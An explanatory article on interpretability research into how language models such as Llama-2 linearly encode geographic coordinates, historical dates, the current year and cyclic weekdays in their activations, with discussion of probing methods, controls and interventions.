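# Linear representations of space, time and quantity in language model activations

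## What does it mean for a language model to represent a place, a date or a number?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it runs, it converts each piece into long lists of numbers. Researchers have used very simple formulas to recover facts about the world outside the text from these lists, such as the latitude of a city, the year a queen died, or the size of a quantity. Most of the models they studied were trained only on text.

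The findings bear on an older dispute about whether language models learn only an enormous collection of surface correlations between words, or whether compressing so much text leaves them with a compact model of the world that produced it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the second view literally and tried to extract a map. Places, dates and numbers suit such a test because the right answers are known and have a geometric structure, with places on a globe, years on a line and weekdays in a cycle.

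### From a place name to a list of numbers

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Suppose it splits the name "Los Angeles" into "Los" and "Angeles". It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table called the embedding matrix. In Llama-2, an open family of models that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. At this point, the vector for "Angeles" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

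Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers that revise these vectors by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process from the standpoint of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. One layer makes two additions:

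x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between tokens. For example, it can add information from "Los" to the vector at "Angeles", so that the vector can represent a city in California instead of a Spanish noun. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix. The values in the middle are the neurons. Each neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and adds to the stream along another. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

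Here, an activation is the list of numbers at one token and one layer. Researchers who study place names usually use the activation at the last token of the name. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Los Angeles", the activation at "Angeles" is the first that the whole name can affect.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe is a small model that a researcher fits on top of the frozen language model. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through Llama-2 and saved the last-token activation of each at every layer. For one layer, this gives a table A with a row for each place and a column for each number in the activation. A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is a matrix of weights W, chosen so that A times W comes close to Y. The usual method is ridge regression:

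Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term penalises squared errors and the second penalises large weights, with λ controlling the strength of the second penalty relative to the first. The second penalty matters because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate can fit chance patterns in its training data. The method is the same for dates, except that Y has a single column of years.

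The probe is then tested on places that were not used to fit it. In their dataset of songs, films and books, Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe fitted on half of an author's novels could predict the dates of the rest from the author's name.

Three scores recur in this literature. The invented example below has four cities, with latitudes rounded, and two probes.

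| City | True latitude | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quito | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Cairo | 30 | 26 | 32 |
| Rome | 42 | 44 | 34 |
| Helsinki | 60 | 52 | 36 |

R² is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared deviation of the true values from their mean. The mean here is 33, and the squared deviations add up to 1,908. Probe A's squared errors add up to 184, so its R² is 0.90. Probe B's add up to 1,544, so its R² is 0.19. A probe that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. Probes on the largest Llama-2 model score about 0.91 on places worldwide.

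Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the values. Both probes put the four cities in the right order from south to north, so both score a perfect 1, even though probe B does not preserve the scale.

Gurnee and Tegmark introduced proximity error, the share of entities whose predictions fall closer to a target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Probe B puts Cairo at 32, two degrees off, but it puts Quito at exactly 30, so one of the three other predictions is closer to Cairo's true position than Cairo's own. Similarly, its prediction for Helsinki is closer to Rome's true position than its prediction for Rome is. Averaged over the four targets, proximity error is about 0.17 for Probe B and 0 for Probe A, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The measure adjusts for how crowded a region is, because a 500 km miss is serious on the East Coast of the United States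 but trivial in Siberia.

### Decodable, structured, used

A good score on unseen names shows that a value is *decodable*, meaning that it can be recovered from the activations with the right weights. People often make the stronger claim that the model "has a map". This can mean that the activations are *structured* like the thing they represent, with neighbouring places near each other before any probe is applied. It can also mean that the model *uses* the value, so that changing it inside the network changes the output as expected.

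A probe can decode a quantity from activations whose structure doesn't reflect that quantity. Suppose each country has its own slot in the activations, set to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe that puts a weight of 62 on Norway's slot and 27 on Egypt's will predict latitude fairly well. But the activations don't place Norway north of Egypt, and every country is equally far from every other. The probe learned the geography from the coordinates used to train it. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility about their own result.

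A probe can also decode information that the network doesn't use. For example, a small network trained to name a city's currency might represent each city as a vector of ten numbers. Nine of them encode the country. The tenth equals the city's latitude, which is left over from the word vectors the network started with, and every later weight that multiplies it is zero. A probe would recover latitude with an R² of 1, but changing the tenth number to 500 wouldn't change the currency the network names.

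Trained networks do carry such leftovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% by chance. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to roughly 60% when the networks started from random ones. In a second experiment, they inserted a "c" at random into half of a set of letter strings as noise, and a probe could still detect it well above chance.

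These were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, not transformers, and each had a narrow task. A general language model is harder to judge because almost any fact about a city might help it predict some continuation. That makes it more plausible in advance that the model uses such a fact, but doesn't show that it does.

### Two senses of "linear"

Papers on this subject say that models represent space or time "linearly", and the word covers two different claims.

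A linear representation of a year can mean two things. The first is that the year can be computed as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, using fixed weights. Geometrically, this is a projection onto a direction. The second is that the activations move along a straight line as the year changes.

A linear readout can recover a value from activations that don't lie on a straight line. Suppose the activation for a value t is (t, t²). A linear readout with weights (1, 0) recovers t exactly, but the points lie on a parabola. Researchers call a curve, loop or sheet of this kind a representation manifold, and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives colours, years and dates as examples.

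Papers usually support claims of linearity by comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one, which tests only the readout. Gurnee and Tegmark replaced their linear probe with a small neural network of 256 neurons, and R² on world places in the largest model rose only from 0.911 to 0.926. This is good evidence that a linear projection is enough to recover the coordinates, but the comparison would give the same result on the parabola. They are careful to add that the features are "at the very least" linearly decodable.

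Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the activations for weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older open models, form a circle. Two projections locate a day on the circle, but no single projection can number the days from Monday to Sunday in equal steps, because Sunday sits next to Monday. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear because it lies in a flat plane, and non-linear because that plane has two dimensions. They count a feature as really two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. A circle meets this test, while latitude and longitude are their example of a pair that might split into independent parts.

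Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that his team's earlier definition had conflated the two ideas. He thinks the property worth keeping is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, however many dimensions they have. On that reading, a successful probe is evidence of mathematical linearity but doesn't rule out curved manifolds. Curvature still matters in practice, though. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fitted separate probes for distributions with means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700, and found enough curvature that any one direction is valid only over a limited range.

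Researchers use principal components to look at the shape of a set of activations without supplying any coordinates or dates. The components are the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order. Plotting the first two or three often reveals a line or a ring. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to the leading components alone, which cut the number of adjustable weights by a factor of a hundred or more. As they added components, rank correlation rose much faster than R². This is Probe B's pattern, in which the order appears before the scale. They take this to mean that the spatial information is prominent in the activations but expressed in the model's own coordinates. Principal components can mislead, though. Olah warns that when the first few give a clean picture, what looks like noise in the rest may be essential to the true geometry.

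### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

A probe is trained, so it may succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this on part-of-speech tagging. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict it, which is possible only by memorising. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*.

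| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gains only a tenth of a point on the real task and could have learned nearly any labelling. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe also memorises a good deal. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that looked highly selective by other tests still scored 74.5% on random tags. The paper questioned whether accuracy on random tags is due to the probe alone, since activations also encode which word they came from.

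For coordinates, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the targets among the places and reported how much smaller the real error was than the shuffled one. When the test places are all new, memorised names don't help, so the shuffled probe can do little better than guess the average, and the control rules out little. A more specific control breaks only the relationship in doubt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of models' intermediate reasoning, shuffled labels only among states at the same position in the chain, because its probes might have been picking up that position. The equivalent for places would be to shuffle coordinates within each country.

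Probing results need baselines as much as controls. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that probes extract significant information even from networks with random weights. Static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, are another natural baseline because they also encode some geographic information. Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, much better than absolute ones. He leaves it to interventions to determine whether the model uses the property.

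### Changing the activations

*Ablation* means removing something, such as a neuron or a direction, and checking what the model then gets wrong. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it in *Amnesic Probing* to BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting information about fine-grained parts of speech this way cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so the loss of dimensions explains only part of the damage.

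The beginnings of phrases gave a different result. A probe identified them with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. When the experimenters hid the target word, as BERT's training does, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The information was present at that layer but had little effect on word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it, so a null result like this applies only to the layer and task tested.

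*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, we can run the model on a sentence about Oslo and save the activation at "Oslo" in one layer. We then run it on the same sentence with "Cairo" in place of "Oslo", and insert the saved activation at "Cairo" in the same layer. If the model now names Norway as the country, the information that determines its answer passes through that position and layer. But the whole activation also carries other information about Oslo, such as its climate and spelling. To test latitude in particular, we have to swap only the part along the latitude direction.

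*Steering* shifts an activation by a chosen amount while the model runs. Engels and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle and predictably changed the model's answers to calendar sums. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) moved activations along a curve that represents time, and this shifted the years in which a model placed famous songs, films and books. A large shift in a straight line can instead move an activation off the manifold to a point that no real text would produce, and the model's behaviour there is poor evidence of how it handles an ordinary date.

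## How accurately can places be read out of a model's activations?

Researchers were recovering geography from text well before transformers existed. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) started from the idea that newspapers mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. Louwerse and Zwaan took 50 large US cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, and counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress these counts to 300 numbers per word. Two words get similar numbers if they appear alongside similar words, even if they never share a paragraph. Finally, the researchers fed the similarity of every pair of cities into multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar items lie close together.

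The method used no coordinates, yet one axis of the layout correlated with true longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). The layout's orientation is arbitrary, so it can come out upside down or as a mirror image. It was much less accurate than the maps made by 28 students in Memphis, who marked the cities on blank paper. The students' average placements correlated with the true positions at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude.

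Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, and this alone might have produced the pattern. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words of mixed text, counting only how often two city names occurred within a few words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) extended the approach to Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

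*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) used what is now the standard method, fitting a linear map to the known coordinates of 124 cities and testing it on 316 others. The map predicted each city's position as a three-dimensional point on the surface of a globe, which avoids the jump in longitude from 180° to −180°. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours, but their longitudes are about 178° and −172°, so a probe that predicts longitude as a single number places them almost as far apart as possible.

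Placing cities at random on the globe gives an average error of 10,007 km. The best word embeddings, from latent semantic analysis of Wikipedia, cut this to 1,437 km, and GloVe, a widely used set trained on 6 billion words, cut it to 2,604 km. A static embedding has only one vector per word, so it can't separate a name's different uses, and many of the worst errors involved names that are more famous as something else. Kobe's vector mostly reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck's reflects the German chancellor.

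Early language models that process context were hardly more accurate than static word embeddings. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard put the names of 3,527 cities into sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted linear probes to the activations. The average error was 3,077 km for the large version of BERT and 4,498 km for GPT-2, compared with 3,447 km for the static embeddings of Word2Vec. Shuffling the coordinates raised the error to about 7,000 km. When the probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec had a lower error than every language model tested. These errors are larger than those of Konkol and colleagues, partly because the earlier study excluded ambiguous and multi-word names.

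Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, but the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the small ones. The largest model in the study had roughly 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as the largest Llama-2.

### The Llama-2 experiments

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets at different scales. The world dataset contains populated places, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, limited to those whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years. The US dataset adds counties, postcodes and colleges. The New York dataset comes from the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, churches, stations and public housing.

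They fitted a separate linear probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models. Pythia is an open model family from 2023, and the versions they used have between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives R² on unseen places for both the linear probe and the small neural network, using activations from 60% of the way through Llama-2-70B's layers.

| Dataset | Places | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
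|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The New York dataset has the lowest scores by a wide margin. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this, because most of its schools and bus stations are obscure compared with the places in the other two datasets. The largest model's advantage over the smaller ones was clearest on this dataset, which they take as a hint that a large enough model could contain a detailed map of a single city.

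Accuracy rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment on the same 39,585 places and also measured accuracy before the first layer. At that point, the vector for the last token of a place's name in Llama-2-7B gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as GloVe. At the best layer, R² is 0.88 for both coordinates.

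This rise seems to come more from working out which place is meant than from combining the tokens in its name. Combining tokens might explain some of it, since the last token of "Los Angeles" is only "Angeles", but averaging the starting vectors of all the tokens in a name gives just 0.53 and 0.60. Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so the city of Kobe has its own vector. These vectors reach 0.79 without processing any context.

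The Pythia models score well below the Llama-2 models throughout. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less data, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

### What the scores mean in kilometres

R² is based on squared errors, so an R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the squared variation unexplained. The typical error is the square root of that, or about 30% of the spread of the coordinates, which is a long way on a world map. For New York, the same calculation gives 80%, so the probe there is only slightly better than placing everything in the middle of the city.

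Barenholtz reported errors in kilometres for the 5,984 test places that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector.

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

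Half of the predictions from Llama-2-7B's activations fall within 758 km of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. This is much more accurate than earlier studies, which had errors of thousands of kilometres, but still too imprecise to tell one end of many European countries from the other.

R² alone can miss large differences in typical error. In the middle two rows, Pythia-2.8B and the article vectors have nearly the same R², yet Pythia's median error is half as large. R² is computed from squared errors, which gives the largest errors great weight, so Pythia must place most locations fairly well and a minority very badly, while the article vectors are moderately wrong almost everywhere.

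### What the neural network probe adds

As with world places, the neural network scores only slightly higher than the linear probe on the United States, by 0.005. On New York it scores 0.047 lower. Such a network can approximate a weighted sum very closely, so its lower score there is a sign of overfitting. At all three scales, the linear probe recovers about as much as the neural network does, whatever shape the places form in the activations.

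*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) studied models trained on descriptions of how nearby places relate to each other. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of individual places, but a linear probe predicting the distance between two places from their joined activations had an R² of only 0.20. We can infer little about the models from this low score, because distance is the square root of a sum of squared differences, and no weighted sum of two places' coordinates can produce it, even if the coordinates are exact.

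### Prompts, capitals and random tokens

In the main experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model only the name of each place. They also tried putting a question before the name, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", and adding a hint that the place was in the US or New York, which might have helped with ambiguous names like City Hall. Neither made much difference in Llama-2-70B. This fits how the model is trained. The text after a place name may depend on the location even if nothing before the name indicates that it will, so having the location available in every case helps the model predict what follows.

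Putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. A plausible reason is that attention adds information from the random tokens to the activation at the end of the name. Those tokens differed from place to place, so a probe would have had no consistent way to remove their effect. The location is therefore robust to sensible changes of wording but not to arbitrary context, and the scores above describe a favourable case, in which no unrelated text precedes the name.

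Writing the names in all capitals also reduced accuracy, but by less. Capitals change how a name is split into tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this makes it harder for the early layers to combine the tokens into a familiar name.

### One code for cities, lakes and buildings

A latitude probe could succeed even if the model had unrelated codes for different kinds of place. For example, the probe might add together one direction for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one kind of place left out, then tested them on that kind. The scores below are proximity errors for Llama-2-70B, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random.

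| Dataset | Kind included in training | Kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.266 | 0.322 |

When one kind of place is left out of a probe's training data, errors on that kind rise but stay far closer to their normal level than to chance, so a probe can place lakes without having trained on any. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't leave out the most common kind in each dataset, which for the world is populated places, so the results show transfer from cities to other features, but they did not test the reverse. We would also expect this transfer if the model attached the same country label to a city and a lake in the same country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested that possibility by leaving out whole countries, and accuracy fell further.

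The first few principal components mostly separate different kinds of place, which explains why a probe needs more than two or three of them to recover a map. But Barenholtz found that a probe on the 300 leading components of Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations reached an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both using the full activations. The full probe's accuracy therefore depends little on its large number of weights.

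### Which places are in the data

All the place names in the world dataset come from English Wikipedia, which skews the data towards English-speaking countries. Kinds of place are also unevenly spread. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations than any other country, so a probe could learn that a station is probably at a British latitude. They also removed places with few page views, so the scores apply to places that people look up. The New York results suggest that accuracy could fall quickly outside that group.

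The format of the names may also have helped the probe. About a quarter of the entries originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't read the activation at the name of a state. But attention can still carry information from "Iowa" forward to the last token, so for these entries the probe may partly be recovering a location stated in the input. Results without these entries would be a useful check.

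### Newer models

The most direct follow-up needs no access to activations at all. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied embedding models, which companies offer as a service for tasks such as search and which return a single vector for a whole text. Instead of fitting a probe to thousands of examples, they chose a few pairs of places at opposite extremes. Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair and adding up the differences gives an axis:

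d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The score of any other place is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. The score is high when the place resembles the first members of the pairs more than the second members.

With two pairs and Google's text-embedding-004, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94 across a set of places. Four examples leave almost no room for memorising, so this is good evidence that the geography is in the vectors and doesn't come from the fitting. However, the places were mostly very famous, so we can't compare these correlations directly with the numbers for Llama-2. When Feuerstein and colleagues stretched the scores to fit a world map, Stonehenge and Machu Picchu landed close to their true positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far off. They suggest that the cause may be its many replicas or the ordinary words in its name. Konkol and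 colleagues had much the same problem with Kobe.

Feuerstein and colleagues also asked whether the model represents longitude as a circle. They took the most viewed populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and scored three stretches of longitude separately, including one from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, where longitude jumps from positive to negative. The correlation with the true order was 0.93 on that stretch, 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo. They think the model may represent longitude as a circle, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because scoring the stretches separately doesn't show that they join up. The Pacific stretch also has few large cities in the middle, so separating Asia and Oceania from the Americas would be enough to produce a high correlation there. In addition, the input included each city's country.

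*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) studied newer models but didn't try to recover coordinates. It tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions about electoral wards in English cities, such as whether one ward is west of another. Linear classifiers detected direction, distance and adjacency in most of the models, including in a region absent from their training data, but did worse on the Mistral models. The models' answers were less reliable. Models often got a statement right and its opposite wrong, which suggests they weren't using a consistent map.

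In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of three recent open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. They report that probes at different layers of the trained models showed signs of spatial organisation. But the models received the location as input, so the probes don't test what a model remembers about a named place.

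Before this training, the descriptions from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B matched the real ones less well than descriptions drawn at random from other listings did. Chu and colleagues infer that the models knew little about the two cities. That would agree with Llama-2's weak New York scores. However, the measure they used compares wording, which gives the random descriptions an advantage because they are already written in the style of Airbnb listings.

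These studies ran the full test, with tens of thousands of place names and a linear probe for coordinates, only on Llama-2 and Pythia. They didn't run it on the largest open models of 2026, or on the proprietary chat models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose activations outside researchers can't obtain. Larger models did better within both families that Gurnee and Tegmark tested, so a current model would probably score higher, but these studies don't show by how much, or whether the improvement would extend to obscure places.

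## How are historical dates and calendar time represented?

Years form a line from early to late, so they need only one coordinate, while places need two. Weekdays and months form cycles, which take at least two directions in the activations.

### Dating people, works and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of dates alongside their datasets of places. The first contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They kept at most 350 people from each decade, using a person's Wikidata number as a rough guide to fame. The second contains songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with the creator's name attached (as in "Stephen King's It") because many titles are generic. The third contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. To select headlines about datable events, they used only those from news desks that cover current affairs and dropped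 any with a question mark.

The linear probes worked as they did for places, with the date as the target. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Entries | Period | R² | Typical error if dates were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 1000 BC–AD 2000 | 0.835 | 350 years |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 1950–2020 | 0.885 | 7 years |
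| News headlines | 28,389 | 2010–2020 | 0.746 | 1.5 years |

The last column gives rough estimates, since Gurnee and Tegmark don't report errors in years. By the same calculation as for places, an R² of 0.835 means the typical error is 41% of the standard deviation of the true dates. Dates spread evenly over 3,000 years have a standard deviation of 866 years, and 41% of that is about 350 years.

The deaths can't be spread evenly, because 300 decades at the limit of 350 people each would hold 105,000 people, nearly three times as many as the dataset contains. If everyone died in the most recent decades that the limit allows, the deaths would cover only about 1,070 years, and the typical error would fall to about 125 years. The real figure probably lies between this and the estimate for an even spread. An R² of about 0.8 over three millennia therefore means that the probe usually places a death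 in the right era but often in the wrong century. As with places, a minority of very large errors could account for much of the typical error, so the median error may be smaller.

Headlines have the lowest R² even though their error in years is the smallest, because R² measures errors against the spread of the dates. Their R² also improves the most with model size, from 0.564 in the smallest Llama-2 to 0.746 in the largest. In the largest model, replacing the linear probe with a neural network changes none of the three scores by more than 0.007.

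For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark also tried adding a full stop and probing the activation there instead of at the last word. This was the only change to the input that clearly improved accuracy. In one of their headlines, "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", the last word names an annual event, and the clue to the date comes earlier, in "Socially Distanced". Attention can carry the clue forward to either position, but the activation at "Hajj" also has to represent the Hajj. A full stop has little meaning of its own, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that its activation contains a summary of the sentence before it.

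Dates transferred less well than places between different kinds of items. When the probe's training data left out one kind of creative work, such as books, proximity error on that kind rose from 0.159 to 0.271, about a third of the way to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The rank correlation stayed high because the probe still put the omitted works in roughly the right order, but it shifted their dates as a group. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this shift to the uneven spread of songs, films and books over time. For historical figures, leaving out a kind of person made no difference.

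### Putting texts in order

A name such as "Cleopatra" contains no date, so a probe has to rely on what the model learned about her. A long text is easier to date because subjects and wording change over the years. Feuerstein and colleagues tested this on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. As they did for places, they built an axis from a few pairs of extreme examples, in this case the three pairs of speeches furthest apart in time.

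They scored the resulting order with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The embedding model voyage-lite-01 scored 0.79, which means about 90% of pairs were in the right order, and OpenAI's ada-002 scored 0.59. When they used only one party's speeches, so that the axis wouldn't pick up a change of party, the scores were between 0.71 and 0.87. Each party had only about 16 speeches, six of which defined the axis, so we can't conclude much from the differences between parties.

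Feuerstein and colleagues then used foreign news from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging each day's articles into one vector. Randomly chosen days gave a good axis when sorted into early and late groups, but a much worse one when left unsorted. The change over time therefore runs through the whole period. However, the axis could only order days that fell between its early and late examples.

They conclude that the axis is local and reflects gradual change in what the news covered, rather than a general timeline. For example, an axis built from 2020 and 2021 might mostly capture the shift from one phase of the pandemic to the next, which wouldn't help with ordering 2024. The order remained when they masked years, events and people's names, but they call those results preliminary.

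### Do distant years bunch together?

People tend to notice the difference between 10 and 20 more than the difference between 500 and 510. This pattern, known as the Weber–Fechner law, implies a roughly logarithmic scale. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models treat years similarly, with the present as the zero point. They had 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1.

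They compared the ratings with a distance measured from a reference year R, which they set to 2025:

d(i, j) = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||, if both years are on the same side of R

d(i, j) = |log|R − i| + log|R − j||, if they are on opposite sides

By this measure, 2000 and 2010 are 0.51 apart, while 1600 and 1610 are only 0.02 apart. The measure predicted most models' ratings better than an ordinary logarithm of the year or the number of differing digits. When the prompt labeled the same values "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithm did best in most models.

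The good fit is weaker evidence of compression than it seems. The formula puts 1825 and 1925 only 0.69 apart but 1925 and 2125 more than 9 apart, so its distances depend mostly on whether two years fall on the same side of 2025. A model that rated all past years as alike and all future years as alike would fit it fairly well.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem with a simpler analysis, which looked for the part of the timeline where models rated neighbouring years as least similar. The result was fairly clear for five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These models separate recent years more finely than distant ones, but the dates are too scattered to establish that the present is the zero point.

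The activations also provided some support. Li and colleagues selected neurons that responded more to a value labelled "Year" than to the same value labelled "Number". In the larger open models, the average activation of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose on both sides. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 accounted for 76% of the variation across past years. The experiment tested only models, so the comparison with people relies on the general law, not on human ratings of the same years.

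### What year is it now?

A model's training data ends at a particular date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures in two ways which year a model treats as the present. One method uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was" or "were", and after the same phrase with a future year, it should predict "is", "are" or "will". This method takes the model's present to be the first year for which the second group of verbs is more probable than the first.

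Across 13 models not further trained as assistants, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. For Llama-3.1-8B, the implied year was 2022, while the training data ran to December 2023. In the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, the implied year rose from 2021–2022 to 2023–2024 when training moved to a second set of texts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted phrases of the form "In 2020 there was" in samples of both sets, and the year implied by these counts alone rose from 2020 to 2024. The models' implied year therefore largely follows how often each tense appears with each year in the training data.

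The other way is to ask for the year, for example by having the model continue a story about the current year that begins "The year is". Before assistant training, the OLMo 2 models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, and the models assigned each answer a probability of only about 5%. After training on examples of instructions and responses, they answered 2023 every time, with a probability of 50% to 60%.

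To find out how OLMo2-7B represents the implied present, van Adrichem and colleagues searched for a single direction that controls verb tense. They swapped the part of the activation along that direction between two prompts with different years, then checked whether the verb changed. It changed as expected when they made the swap at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. They found no such direction in a network with random weights. But the verb shows only whether the year is past, so the direction may encode which side of the present a year lies on rather than the year itself.

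No consistent mechanism was found for the year a model states as current, and this stated year changed separately from the year implied by the model's choice of tense. Giving a model a new current year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the implied year in only 1.7%. Editing the weights to change the implied year left the stated year almost unchanged. A model can therefore state the year in its prompt correctly while its choice of tense still follows its training data.

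### Weekdays and months as circles

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without searching specifically for weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Two directions are enough to describe any point on a circle, but almost every point requires both, and training penalises each direction used. So the dictionary tends to contain many directions spread around the circle, with neighbours pointing nearly the same way.

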